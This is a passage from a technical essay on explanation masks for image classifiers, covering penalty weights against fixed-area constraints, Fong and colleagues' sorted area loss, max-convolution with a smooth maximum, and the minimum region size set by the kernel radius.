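If every score in the table doubles while $\lambda$ stays at 15, the 20% mask, which previously had the higher total, 6 to 5, now totals $18-3=15$, and the 40% mask totals $22-6=16$. The selected mask is therefore twice as large. Multiplying the weights and biases of the network's last layer by two has this effect. It doubles all the raw scores but keeps their order, so the network's answers don't change.

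Doubling the score does not change the fixed-area masks, because the mask with the highest score at 20% area still has the highest score. The same is true of any strictly increasing transformation of the score, including nonlinear ones such as a logarithm.

This matters when comparing masks. Suppose masks are computed for two networks on the same flute photograph with the same penalty weight, and one covers 20% of the image and the other 40%. The second network may need more of the flute to recognise it, or its raw scores may simply be larger. The same ambiguity arises when comparing two classes in one network, or two photographs that the network scores at 12 and 24. Fixing the area at 20% removes this ambiguity because the masks can then differ only in shape and position. But the scores are still on different scales, so a score of 9 in one network and 18 in the other doesn't show that the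 second mask captured more of the evidence.

With a penalty, dividing each score by the original photograph's score would cancel the doubling, but raw scores have no natural zero. Adding the same constant to every class's raw score changes this ratio while leaving the softmax probabilities unchanged. Dividing also does not remove differences in the curve's shape, which can vary between a raw score and a probability even when both give the same fixed-area masks.

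To see this, take a network with only two classes and suppose that the other class's raw score stays at 0. The probability is then $1/(1+e^{-\Phi})$, where $\Phi$ is the raw score of the class being explained:

| Area kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best raw score | −4 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Best probability | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The raw scores rise by 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1, so their curve is concave and each area has a weight that selects it. Any $\lambda$ between 20 and 25 selects the 10% mask. With probabilities, no weight selects the 10% mask, because it beats the empty one only if $\lambda$ is below about 1.6 and beats the 20% mask only if $\lambda$ is above about 4.4. Whether a penalty can reach a given area therefore depends on the units of the score as well as on the photograph and the network.

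The invariance of fixed-area masks has limits too. An ImageNet classifier's probability for "flute" depends on the raw scores of all 1,000 classes, so a mask that raises the flute's raw score might lower its probability by raising the oboe's score even more. The best 10% mask for the raw score may therefore not be the best for the probability. Under the hybrid objective, the best mask can also change when the scores are transformed, because the objective subtracts one score from another. If mask A scores 10 inside and 4 outside, and mask B scores 12 inside and 7 outside, A wins by 6 to 5, but if all the scores are squared, B wins by 95 to 84.

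Weighted sums have long had a reputation for this problem. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) describes them as a standard technique for mapping the trade-offs between competing goals. Das and Dennis later proved that an alternative method does not depend on the relative scales of the goals. Unlike weighted sums, it also turns evenly spaced parameters into evenly spaced solutions. In the first table, the evenly spaced weights 15, 25 and 35 all select the 20% mask, and the next weight, 45, gives a tie between that mask and the empty one.

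### Two weights at once

Restoring the roughness penalty replaces the curve with a surface. Let $G(a,s)$ be the best score for a mask of area $a$ and roughness $s$. The penalised search then maximises

$$G(a,s) - \lambda a - \beta s,$$

and a tilted plane takes the place of the tangent line, with slope $\lambda$ in the direction of area and $\beta$ in the direction of roughness. If the surface isn't concave, some combinations of area and roughness are unreachable for any pair of weights.

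The two weights also interfere with each other. Suppose there are only two candidate masks. One covers 20% of the image, scores 9 and has a roughness of 4. The other covers 40%, scores 11 and has a roughness of 1. At $\lambda=15$ their totals are $6-4\beta$ and $5-\beta$. The larger mask has the higher total once $\beta$ exceeds one third, so raising $\beta$ past that point to get a smoother mask also doubles the mask's area. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues similarly found that both weights affected mask size in their brain scans.

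When the area is fixed, a stricter smoothness requirement may change the mask's shape and position or lower its score, but it can't change the area. Someone could also fix the area and keep a roughness penalty. The penalty couldn't change the area either, but the balance between score and roughness would still depend on the scale of the score.

### Penalties and constraints elsewhere in deep learning

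Researchers who train one network for several tasks face the same choice when they combine the losses in a weighted sum. According to *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019), such sums can find solutions only on the convex part of the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which no task can improve without another getting worse. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that weighted sums cannot in general reach all of these trade-offs, even for linear networks, and that the mild non-convexity of a two-layer linear network is enough to cause gaps. These gaps do little harm if nobody wants a solution that lies in them. The same paper also calls for a new theory to explain why weighted sums work so well in practice on modern networks.

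The best measured example of a jump comes from pruning, the removal of unneeded parts of a network. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier with a penalty on its density, the share of its internal gates that remain active. Density stayed above 80% as the penalty weight increased over several orders of magnitude, then suddenly fell below 40%. When they constrained the density instead, the network reached a wide range of targets. The jump resembles the one in the invented table, but penalty weights between the ones they tried might have produced the densities in between.

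Ramirez and colleagues ran a similar test on a small classification task, requiring the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less and the six largest raised it to 75% or more, so none gave 70%. They also tried adjusting the weight during training, raising it while the average was below 70% and lowering it while the average was above. This method needs a step size for the weight, and 15 of the same 20 values, used as step sizes, brought the average to 70%. The resulting classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the closest penalty weight that satisfied the constraint. They acknowledge that a finer search might find a penalty weight that works, somewhere between 1 and 2.15. Unlike the cosine example, which shows that a suitable weight may not exist, this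 experiment mainly shows that one can be hard to find.

Finding a penalty weight also takes less computation for masks than for training. In a pruning experiment, Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full training runs to find a weight that gave a density of 50%. Seven mask searches per photograph would be manageable for one photograph but a burden for thousands, because each has its own curve and may need its own weight.

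Some work on attribution also replaces a limit with a penalty. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) defines the mask as the one that disturbs the output least while keeping at most $\ell$ components of the input. One of its practical methods instead uses an L1 penalty, whose weight controls how sparse the mask is. If the trade-off isn't convex, there may be no weight that gives the mask in the definition.

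*Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) keeps the limit on area. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm repeatedly finds the allowed mask that looks best according to the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it. An average of two allowed masks is also allowed, so the search never exceeds the limit, which gives "precise control over the sparsity" of the result. The paper also optimises a single ranking of the pixels for its average performance across all sizes, which avoids committing to one size.

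### The area is still a choice

Fixing the area replaces the penalty weight with another number the researcher has to choose, but one that is easier to interpret. Anyone can check whether a mask covers 10% of a photograph, and 10% means the same thing for every network. Still, nothing about a flute photograph makes 10% the right area or 0.0001 the right weight.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements that are not negotiable, such as a memory limit on a phone, and consider penalties more natural for preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold. Mask area looks much more like the second kind, because people want an explanation to be small but don't need it to cover exactly 10% of the picture. A fixed area also forces the mask to fill that area even when less would do. If a traffic light fills 2% of a photograph, a 10% mask has to include another 8% that may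 not matter, whereas a penalty allows a smaller mask. The general case for constraints therefore doesn't carry over to masks very well, and the case for fixing the area rests mainly on comparability and on being able to obtain masks of every area.

The requirement could instead apply to the score. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) starts from the problem of finding the smallest set of inputs that keeps the disturbance of the output below $\epsilon$, although it too then switches to a weighted sum. Fong and colleagues define the extremal perturbation similarly, as the mask with the smallest area whose score reaches $\Phi_0$. Requiring the classifier to score the masked image at least as highly as the original is more natural than requiring the mask to cover 10% of the image, but the user must still choose $\Phi_0$.

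### Local search under either form

So far we have assumed that the search finds the best mask. In practice both methods search locally, so a penalised mask may not be the best mask of its area. The fixed-area search may also settle on the wrong object, in which case the mask's score is only a lower bound on $F(a)$.

Local search can even produce areas that the theory excludes. In the first table, at $\lambda=30$, the 5% mask has a total of 0.5, while its neighbours at 0% and 10% both have 0. A search that starts from a very small mask could stop at 5% and miss the 20% mask, which has a total of 3. A search that starts from a large mask would probably stop at 20%, so the area depends on the starting mask as well as the weight. With a fixed area, the starting mask can still affect the mask's final position but not its size.

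Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constrained methods aren't guaranteed to find the global optimum on non-convex problems and may oscillate or diverge, but they note that the penalised problem is just as non-convex. In their cosine example, adjusting the weight by plain gradient steps doesn't converge, and they had to damp the adjustments. With the invented scores, a researcher who adjusted $\lambda$ to reach 10% would probably have a similar problem, with the weight hovering around 45 while the mask flipped between empty and 20%.

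One remedy is to penalise the distance from the target area instead of the area itself. Maximising $F(a)-c\,(a-0.1)^2$ over the six areas in the first table gives 10% for every $c$ above 600. If the scores double, the threshold rises to 1,200, but any weight above that still gives the same mask. If intermediate areas were also allowed, the chosen area would be slightly above 10% and would get closer to it as $c$ grows. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism because the penalties apply only when a constraint is violated. Fong and colleagues' area loss also penalises only the deviation from a target, so their method can include a weight $\lambda$ without bringing back the old trade-off.

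## How is a mask held to a fixed area?

Gradient descent can hold a mask to 10% of the image only if that requirement is expressed as a number it can lower. The mask is defined to contain only zeros and ones, but gradient descent changes each value a little at a time, so it can't flip a pixel from 0 to 1. Fong and colleagues therefore allow any value between 0 and 1 during the search, so they also need a way to bring the mask back to zeros and ones by the end.

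### Counting and averaging

Penalising the difference between the target area and the number of pixels with values close to 1, say above 0.9, doesn't work with gradient descent. The count doesn't change when a pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.6, and it jumps by one when a pixel crosses 0.9, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

A soft count can have a usable derivative. Each pixel contributes a fraction that rises smoothly with its value $m$, for instance $1/(1+e^{-(m-0.9)/w})$, where the designer chooses the width $w$. With $w=0.02$, a pixel at 0.5 contributes about two billionths, and the derivative is practically zero. With $w=0.2$, the derivative is large enough to use, but a pixel at 0.62 contributes about 0.2, so ten such pixels count as two full ones. Fong and colleagues rejected soft counting because it adds $w$ as a setting.

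Penalising a mask's average value can control its total area, but it doesn't force each pixel to be fully on or off. In *Constrained-CNN Losses for Weakly Supervised Segmentation*, Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to outline body parts in medical scans from a few labelled pixels. They added up the network's pixel probabilities and penalised the squared amount by which the total fell outside a known range of sizes. This penalty has the same derivative with respect to every pixel probability, and it is zero for a uniformly grey output whose total is within the range.

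Fong and colleagues object that this approach does not encourage binary masks. This is a serious problem for explaining a classifier. A mask with the value 0.5 everywhere has an average of 50% and blurs the whole flute photograph only moderately. The classifier may well still recognise the flute, but the mask does not show where the flute is.

### Sorting the mask

The area loss of Fong and colleagues compares the whole distribution of mask values with the distribution that a correct mask would have. The program flattens the mask into a list and sorts it from smallest to largest. It then compares the result with a reference list $r_a$, which has $(1-a)|\Omega|$ zeros followed by $a|\Omega|$ ones, and adds up the squared differences:

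$$R_a(m) = \|\operatorname{vecsort}(m) - r_a\|^2.$$

The search then looks for

$$m_a = \operatorname*{argmax}_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \; \Phi(m\otimes x) - \lambda R_a(m).$$

For a mask of ten cells and a target of 20%, the reference list is eight zeros and two ones:

| Mask | Average | Area loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cells at 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Four cells at 0.5, six at 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Two cells at 0.9, eight at 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
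| Two cells at 1, eight at 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Three cells at 1, seven at 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Ten cells at 1 | 1.0 | 8 |

The uniform mask in the first row has the right average, but eight cells differ from their targets by 0.2 and two differ by 0.8, so the loss is $8\times0.04+2\times0.64=1.6$. For a mask of only zeros and ones, the loss is the number of extra or missing ones. In general, it is the squared distance from the mask to the nearest binary mask of the right area. The loss doesn't depend on where the ones are, so all 45 ways of placing two ones among ten cells have a loss of zero, and only the classifier's score distinguishes them.

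To see how the gradient works, suppose the ten cells have these values, in their order in the image:

0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0

The two largest values, 0.9 and 0.7, have a target of 1, and the rest have a target of 0. The loss is 0.65, and its derivative for each cell is 2 × (value − target). That gives −0.2 for the cell at 0.9, −0.6 for the cell at 0.7 and +1.2 for the cell at 0.6. A step of gradient descent on the area loss therefore raises the cell at 0.7 and lowers the cell at 0.6, although their values are almost equal.

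Gradients can be backpropagated through the sorting step. PyTorch's sorting function returns the sorted values and their original positions. As Fong and colleagues explain in their supplement, the values are differentiable although the positions are not, so the backward pass "unsorts" the gradient by sending each derivative back to the cell it belongs to. If two cells swap ranks at the boundary between zeros and ones, the loss stays continuous but its derivatives jump.

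Because every cell has a target of either 0 or 1, the loss drives the mask towards binary values. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) used the same loss for masks over time series in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*. They measured how close the masks were to binary using entropy, which is 0 for a cell at 0 or 1 and highest, about 0.69, for a cell at 0.5. In one test they wrote the model themselves, so they knew which 130 cells mattered. The total entropy over those cells can be at most about 90. Their masks averaged 7.1, while four other attribution methods averaged between 48.3 and 54.7.

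A mask can have low entropy and still have its ones in the wrong places. In the same test, the masks found on average 68% of the cells that mattered, compared with 14% to 16% for the other methods. But none of those methods optimises a mask, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the area loss from the effect of using a mask at all.

### Does the weight matter?

Fong and colleagues start the weight $\lambda$ on the area loss at 300 and double it after one third and two thirds of the 1,600 iterations, so it ends at 1,200. They say they make it "as large as numerics allow" so that the mask satisfies the constraint almost exactly. They argue that $\lambda$ then has little effect on which mask the search finds, as with a logarithmic barrier.

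The area loss is only loosely comparable to a barrier. For a constraint of the form $z\le 0$, a logarithmic barrier adds $-\frac{1}{t}\log(-z)$ to the loss. This term grows to infinity as $z$ approaches 0 from below, so a search that starts inside the allowed region can't leave it. *Bounding boxes for weakly supervised segmentation* (2020) notes that a barrier has a gradient even while the constraint holds, and that this gradient gets steeper near the boundary. The area loss has no gradient when the constraint holds exactly, and it is finite everywhere. The mask search also starts from a mask of all ones, which is far from satisfying the constraint unless the target area is close to 100%. An exact-area constraint also has no interior where a barrier search could start.

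The area loss is a quadratic penalty whose weight grows during the search. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) warn in *Constrained Deep Networks* that penalties do not guarantee that the constraint holds and that their weights need careful tuning. Sarpong and Commey's term "hard area constraint" describes the problem that Fong and colleagues want to solve rather than what the program does.

The claim about $\lambda$ is mostly right when the area constraint is nearly satisfied, even if the analogy is poor. Suppose that making one cell of a small mask fully visible would add 30 to the score, at a steady rate. If the cell's target is 0, its value $m$ settles where the score's gradient, 30, balances the area loss's gradient, $2\lambda m$. This gives $m=0.05$ when $\lambda=300$ and $m=0.0125$ when $\lambda=1200$. Quadrupling the weight only makes a faint cell fainter and leaves the cells at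 1 unchanged.

But this assumes that the right cells are already at 1, and $\lambda$ also affects which cells get there. Suppose a mask has two cells and room for one. Cell A starts at 0.5 and cell B at 0.4, and the score is $10\,m_A + 30\,m_B$, so B is the better choice. But A ranks higher, so its target is 1 and B's is 0. At $\lambda=300$, the combined gradient raises A at a rate of 310 and lowers B at a rate of 210. The search ends with A at 1, B at 0.05 and a score of 11.5.

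Now suppose the search begins with $\lambda=1$. A rises at a rate of 11 and B at 29.2, so B overtakes A when both are at about 0.56. If $\lambda$ jumps to 300 just afterwards, B goes to 1, A falls to about 0.02 and the score is 30.2. Both searches end with the same weight and almost exactly the right area, but they give opposite explanations. A large $\lambda$ is therefore fairly harmless at the end of a search, but early on it can fix the ranking before the score has had much influence on it.

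Whether 300 is large in this sense depends on whether the area loss adds up the squared differences over all pixels or averages them. The formula adds them up, over 50,176 pixels for a 224×224 image, while Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* averages them. If the program averages, and a region covering 10% of the image adds 10 to the raw class score, spread evenly over its pixels, the score raises the mask value at each of these pixels at a rate of 0.002. If one of them has a mask value of 0.5 and ranks outside the top 10%, the area loss lowers that value at a rate of 0.006 in the first third of the search, already three times as strong as the score, and 0.024 in the last third. If the program added the differences up instead, the area loss would be about 50,000 times stronger.

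The first ranking also doesn't depend on the photograph. In a ten-cell mask of all ones, every cell ties, so the sorting function's tie-breaking rule determines which two have a target of 1. The illustration in the supplement starts from a mask of 0.5 instead, which has the same problem. Smoothing probably makes this harmless. As in the 2017 method, each value on the smaller grid controls a patch of pixels, and the pixels in a patch have many different ranks. Their derivatives therefore partly cancel, and the score can determine which patches stay visible.

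Crabbé and van der Schaar designed their schedule around this issue. They typically start $\lambda$ at 0.1 and increase it a thousandfold over the search. At first the model's output has the most influence and raises the cells that matter, and later the area loss moves the values to 0 or 1. This seems a better way to avoid freezing the ranking early, but someone still has to choose the starting weight and how fast it grows. Fong and colleagues report no comparison of schedules, so their claim that $\lambda$ has little effect is not backed by measurements on real photographs.

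### What smooth edges add

The masks in $\mathcal{M}$ are smooth, so they can't go from 1 to 0 between adjacent pixels. The pixels along the edge of a region have intermediate values, and each adds to the area loss. No smooth mask can have exactly zero loss unless the target area is 0% or 100%.

Fong and colleagues count this as a benefit. A mask with a shorter boundary has fewer grey pixels and so a lower loss, which encourages compact masks. But the area loss therefore implicitly penalizes boundary length, with a weight set by $\lambda$.

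A rough calculation gives the size of this penalty. If the mask falls steadily from 1 to 0 over $w$ pixels, each pixel of boundary adds about $w/12$ to the summed loss. For $w=20$ and a target of 10% of a 224×224 image, a single disc has a boundary of about 251 pixels, and two equal discs with the same total area have about 355. Using two discs instead of one therefore raises the summed loss by about 173, or 0.0035 after averaging over the image. This increase is equivalent to about 1 point of score at $\lambda=300$ and about 4 at $\lambda=1200$.

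So if a photograph shows two flutes, the combined objective would favour a single disc on one flute unless a mask covering part of both scored about 4 points more. If $\lambda$ grew without limit, the objective would favour the shortest boundary whatever the score. In practice the effect can't be overwhelming, since the supplement shows masks that pick out separate objects of the same class. Still, a term that was supposed to control only the area has reintroduced a trade-off between score and shape.

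Karimzadeh and colleagues avoid this in the fixed-area version of their method. They draw the mask as a closed contour and penalise the absolute difference between the area inside it and the target area. The penalty requires no sorting, and soft edges add nothing to it.

### Masks over channels

Fong and colleagues also used the area loss to mask the 528 channels of inception4d, an intermediate layer of GoogLeNet, where smoothness plays no part. Each channel is a 14×14 map of how strongly the network responds to some learned pattern at each place in the image. The mask is a list of 528 numbers, each of which multiplies one whole channel, so a channel multiplied by 0 contributes nothing to the rest of the network.

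Neighbouring channels have no particular relation, so the mask doesn't need to be smooth. The area loss can then reach zero, with exactly the chosen number of channels on and the others off.

They ran this search for 21 targets, from 1 channel to all 528, with 300 iterations each. The weight rose steadily from 0 to 1,500 over the first 150 iterations, then stayed there. The score alone therefore guides the search at the start, whereas for image masks the weight starts at 300.

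For each photograph, Fong and colleagues reported the smallest target number of channels at which the raw class score was at least as high as with all channels on. The main paper's example needed 25 channels, and its score rose steadily with the number of channels. The supplement has pictures for 42 photographs, at least 17 of which needed only one channel. To find channels that matter for a whole class, they averaged the masks for all the class's validation photographs and picked the channel with the highest average.

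It is surprising that one channel out of 528 is enough so often. This may be partly because switching channels off also removes evidence against the class. Other classes' raw scores can rise too, so GoogLeNet may give a different answer even when the class's score reaches its original value.

The labels in the supplement suggest another possible reason. The photographs in the channel pictures also appear in the comparison with the 2017 masks, but with different labels. The first three are labelled sea snake, alp and Shetland sheepdog in the comparison, but chain mail, skunk and Italian greyhound in the channel pictures, even though their caption mentions snakes. The masks are fine if only the printed labels are wrong. But if the search also used the wrong classes, its target for the snake photograph was the score for chain mail. That score is probably low, so a single channel could easily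 reach it.

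## How are masks kept smooth without a smoothness penalty?

A mask over pixels, unlike one over channels, has to be smooth, or the search finds patterns like the swirls on the espresso cup. In 2019, Fong and colleagues dropped the total-variation penalty and built every mask from soft-edged discs of one fixed size. The search can then produce only smooth masks, even when a rough one would score higher.

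### Merging discs into a mask

The program adjusts a parameter mask $\bar m$, a coarse grid of values between 0 and 1. For a 224×224 image, the grid has 32×32 cells, one for every 7 pixels in each direction. The program turns each cell into a soft disc, centred on the cell and as bright as the cell's value, and merges the discs into the full-size mask.

The obvious way to merge them is ordinary smoothing, in which each pixel of the mask is a weighted average of the cells around it:

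$$m(u) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{v} k(u-v)\,\bar m(v).$$

The kernel $k$ gives the weight of a cell at each distance, and dividing by $Z$, the sum of the weights, makes the result an average. But averaging lowers the peaks. For example, in a single row of cells, the kernel 0.1, 0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.1 has a sum of 2.4. If one cell is at 1 and the rest are at 0, the average at the active cell is 1/2.4, or about 0.42.

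Averaging conflicts with the area loss, which pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1, because the averaged mask reaches 1 only where all five cells under the kernel are at 1. The problem is much worse in two dimensions. With the kernel in Facebook's released program, a single active cell would reach only about 0.03, and keeping one pixel completely sharp would take a block of 9×9 active cells, 63 pixels wide.

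Leaving out the division by 2.4 would restore the peak, but two adjacent active cells would add up to 1.6. Clipping the result at 1 gives 0.1, 0.7, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.1. The steepest step in that row is 0.6, compared with 0.5 in the kernel, so the clipped mask is rougher than the discs it came from.

Fong and colleagues take the largest product instead of the sum:

$$m(u) = \max_{v}\; k(u-v)\,\bar m(v).$$

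They call this max-convolution. Where discs overlap, the mask takes the brightest value. With one active cell, the row becomes 0.1, 0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.1, so the peak stays at 1. With two adjacent active cells, it becomes 0.1, 0.6, 1, 1, 0.6, 0.1, and no step is steeper than before.

### What the lemma proves

Fong and colleagues state two properties of max-convolution as a lemma, assuming that the parameter mask and the kernel take values between 0 and 1 and that the kernel equals 1 at its centre.

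First, the mask is at least as large as the parameter mask at every position, and never above 1. The maximum at $u$ includes the cell at $u$, which contributes $k(0)\,\bar m(u) = \bar m(u)$, so the maximum is at least $\bar m(u)$. It can't exceed 1 because it is taken over products of two numbers between 0 and 1. Where the parameter mask is 1, the mask is therefore also 1.

The second property is that the mask changes no faster than the kernel. Suppose the kernel changes by at most $K$ per pixel, and compare two pixels $u$ and $u'$, where $m(u)$ is the larger value. Let $v$ be the cell that gives the maximum at $u$, so that $m(u) = k(u-v)\,\bar m(v)$. The same cell is also available at $u'$, so $m(u')$ is at least $k(u'-v)\,\bar m(v)$. Subtracting gives

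$$m(u)-m(u') \;\le\; \bar m(v)\,\big[k(u-v)-k(u'-v)\big] \;\le\; K\,\|u-u'\|,$$

because $\bar m(v)$ is at most 1. (Fong and colleagues prove it the same way in their supplement, with a few misprinted symbols.)

The kernel limits how steep the smoothed mask can be for every parameter mask. Fong and colleagues point out that ordinary averaging limits steepness too. The advantage of taking the maximum is that the mask can have gradual edges and still reach 1.

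The lemma does not limit how many separate regions a mask can have. A second disc on the other side of the picture is just as smooth as the first, although total variation would penalise its extra boundary. The area loss still slightly favours a single compact region, but the way the mask is generated does not.

### From the hard maximum to the smooth one

The program does not use the maximum in the lemma. At each pixel, a hard maximum depends only on the cell with the largest contribution, so backpropagation gives every other cell a derivative of zero. If two cells contribute 0.60 and 0.55 at a pixel, that pixel gives the search information about the effect of changing the first cell but not the second. Fong and colleagues describe such gradients as sparse.

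They are especially unhelpful at the start, when every cell is at 1. With the released kernel, a pixel at the centre of a cell has nine cells tied for the maximum. Lowering any one of them leaves the mask unchanged, because the other eight still hold the pixel at 1.

The program therefore uses a smooth maximum. Writing $f(v)$ for the product $k(u-v)\,\bar m(v)$, it computes

$$\operatorname{smax}_T f = \frac{\sum_v f(v)\,e^{f(v)/T}}{\sum_v e^{f(v)/T}}.$$

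This is an average of the products in which larger ones get exponentially more weight. The temperature $T$ controls how much more. Fong and colleagues set $1/T$ to about 20, so a cell whose product is 0.05 below the largest gets 37% as much weight, and one that is 0.25 below gets less than 1%.

For the row with a single active cell, the different ways of merging give these values:

| | At the active cell | One cell away | Two cells away |
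|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maximum | 1 | 0.60 | 0.100 |
| Smooth maximum, $1/T=20$ | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.065 |
| Smooth maximum, $1/T=5$ | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.029 |
| Smooth maximum, $1/T=1$ | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Weighted average | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.042 |

At very high temperatures, the smooth maximum approaches the plain mean of the five products, which is 0.2 at the active cell. Fong and colleagues liken this limit to ordinary smoothing. The mean has the same shape as the ordinary smoothing result but is lower, because it divides by the number of cells instead of by the sum of the kernel.

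The lemma doesn't hold for the smooth maximum. In the second row of the table, the mask rises by 0.535 between the last two columns, although no step in the kernel exceeds 0.5. The first property fails as well. In the released program, when every cell is at 1, the mask is only 0.985 at the centre of a cell, because some of the weight goes to more distant cells with smaller products.

Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, study this formula as the Boltzmann operator, which a learning program can use to combine the estimated values of several actions. Unlike a hard maximum, the operator is not a non-expansion, so its output can change by more than any of its inputs. In a small decision problem they constructed, repeated updates with the operator had two stable solutions, and a learning program alternated between them.

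A mask search doesn't feed its output back into the formula like that, so it needn't have the same instability. But non-expansion would extend the lemma to the smooth maximum, since moving from one pixel to the next changes each product by at most $K$.

The smooth maximum also gives some cells a negative derivative. If two cells have products of 0.60 and 0.50, a small increase in the second lowers the result, because it takes weight away from the first. This happens to any cell whose product is below the current output by more than $T$, which is 0.05 here. So when a brighter pixel would improve the score, the gradient raises the cells with the largest products there and lowers the weaker ones. This may help produce clean masks, but it could also preserve the lead of whichever cells were largest early in the optimization.

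Asadi and Littman propose an alternative called mellowmax, which takes the logarithm of the average exponential:

$$\operatorname{mm}_\omega(f) = \frac{1}{\omega}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} e^{\omega f(v)}\Big).$$

It is a non-expansion and never decreases when an input rises, so masks made with it would satisfy the steepness limit. But it would bring back the problem with peaks, because the released program merges 81 cells at each pixel. With $\omega=20$, the merged value would reach only 0.78 if a single cell were active.

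### The kernel in pixels

The code that Facebook released uses the kernel

$$k(z) = e^{-2\max(0,\;z-0.5)^2},$$

where $z$ is the distance from the centre of the disc divided by a radius of 21 pixels. The kernel stays at 1 for the first 10.5 pixels, falls to 0.5 at 22.9 pixels and reaches 0.1 at about 33 pixels.

(The 2019 paper prints a different kernel, $\exp(\max\{0,z-1\}^2/4)$, which grows with distance and so can't be right. Adding the missing minus sign doesn't give the released one either. With the same radius of 21 pixels, a single disc would then cover about a fifth of the picture, which would make it impossible to produce the paper's 5% masks.)

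The kernel is steepest 21 pixels from the centre, where it falls by 0.058 per pixel. With a hard maximum, the mask would therefore take at least $1/0.058 \approx 17$ pixels to fall from 1 to 0. The kernel is less steep at both ends of the slope, so it takes about 18 pixels just to fall from 0.9 to 0.1.

The smooth maximum makes the edge somewhat steeper. Around a single active cell, the mask falls from 0.235 to 0.161 between 27 and 28 pixels from the centre, a change of 0.074, where the lemma would allow 0.058. The released program also considers only a 9×9 window of cells for each pixel. Because of how the window lines up with the grid, a disc is cut off both 28 pixels above its centre and 28 pixels to the left of it, where the mask drops from 0.16 to 0 in one step. These changes are much smaller than the pixel-to-pixel jumps of an unconstrained mask, but the proof does not cover the masks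 that people actually compute.

### The smallest region a mask can show

The disc from one fully active cell is at least 0.5 over a radius of 22.9 pixels, which makes an area of

$$\pi \times 22.9^2 \approx 1640 \text{ pixels},$$

or 3.3% of a 224×224 image. Adding up the mask values, instead of counting pixels above 0.5, gives nearly the same share.

Fong and colleagues used some smaller targets. In their version of the pointing game, the smallest was 2.5% for PASCAL, a collection of labelled photographs, and 1.8% for COCO, another collection whose objects tend to be smaller.

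The released program complicates the comparison slightly because it measures area on a 260×260 mask that includes a margin around the picture. A disc covers 2.4% of this mask, so the 2.5% target is almost exactly one disc, but the 1.8% target is still too small. For a single disc and a hard maximum, the area loss at the 1.8% target is lowest when the cell's value is about 0.84, so even the centre of the region would be slightly blurred. This would matter to someone reading the 1.8% mask as an outline, but it matters little for the pointing game, which uses only the strongest point of the map and for which Fong and colleagues blurred the combined masks again anyway.

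(Because of the margin, the nominal area also differs from the visible one. If a region lies well inside a 224×224 picture, a mask that meets a 10% target covers about 13.5% of the picture.)

At the 5% area target, the smallest in the paper's main pictures, the mask has room for about two discs. The search can place them side by side, overlap them or lower the values of some cells, but it can't produce a thin or intricate shape. The parameter mask has 1,024 values, more than the 784 of the 2017 method, yet only about 30 discs fit into the picture without much overlap.

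Gaps have a minimum size too. If two active cells are 28 pixels apart, the mask between them stays at about 0.95, so the two discs merge into one region. The mask between them doesn't fall below 0.5 until they are 49 pixels apart, more than a fifth of the picture's width. Two flutes closer than that would appear as one region, even if the network responded to each separately.

### A weight replaced by a length

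The radius does the work that the smoothness weight did in 2017. Its effect on the mask can be calculated before running any search:

| Radius in pixels | Shortest fall from 1 to 0 | Area of one disc | Share of a 224×224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 9 pixels | 411 pixels | 0.8% |
| 21 | 17 pixels | 1,642 pixels | 3.3% |
| 42 | 35 pixels | 6,568 pixels | 13.1% |

Setting a radius is an improvement on setting a penalty weight. The edge width at $\lambda_2=0.01$ depended on the photograph, the network and the scale of the score, so it couldn't be predicted. A radius of 21 pixels gives the same disc for every photograph and network, even if the raw scores are doubled.

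But the radius is still a setting, and halving or doubling it changes the area of the smallest possible region by a factor of four. The effect also depends on image size. With the default radius, one disc covers 13% of a 112×112 image and only 0.8% of a 448×448 one, so the program's defaults produce masks with very different levels of detail for the same photograph at different resolutions. Fong and colleagues write that their innovations "remove all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimization problem". For smoothness, this is true only in the sense that the setting has moved from the objective to the generation of the mask.

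The old roughness penalty still allowed a small, sharp region if it raised the score enough to outweigh the penalty. A fixed kernel rules out any region smaller than the disc at full strength, however much that region would raise the score.

The grid step probably matters less, because moving a disc to the nearest cell shifts it by at most about 3.5 pixels in each direction, and the disc's flat centre is 21 pixels across. A 14-pixel step would still cause no dips between neighbouring active cells, but it would leave only a quarter as many values to adjust in the search.

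### Details that smooth masks can't separate

The main published criticism of smooth masks is that they can't separate the pattern a classifier uses from the irrelevant content that often overlaps it. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a child playing a harp. A smooth mask that keeps the harp also keeps much of the child, so it can't show whether the classification depends on the child.

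ShearletX writes the photograph as a weighted sum of shearlets, which are small elongated wave patterns with various positions, sizes and directions, and then finds a mask over the weights. Removing a shearlet can delete one edge or texture and leave another at the same place. For the harp photograph, ShearletX keeps the harp and removes most of the child, which suggests that the network can recognise the harp on its own. In a photograph of hangers that a network had misclassified as a crab, it brings out a crab-like shape.

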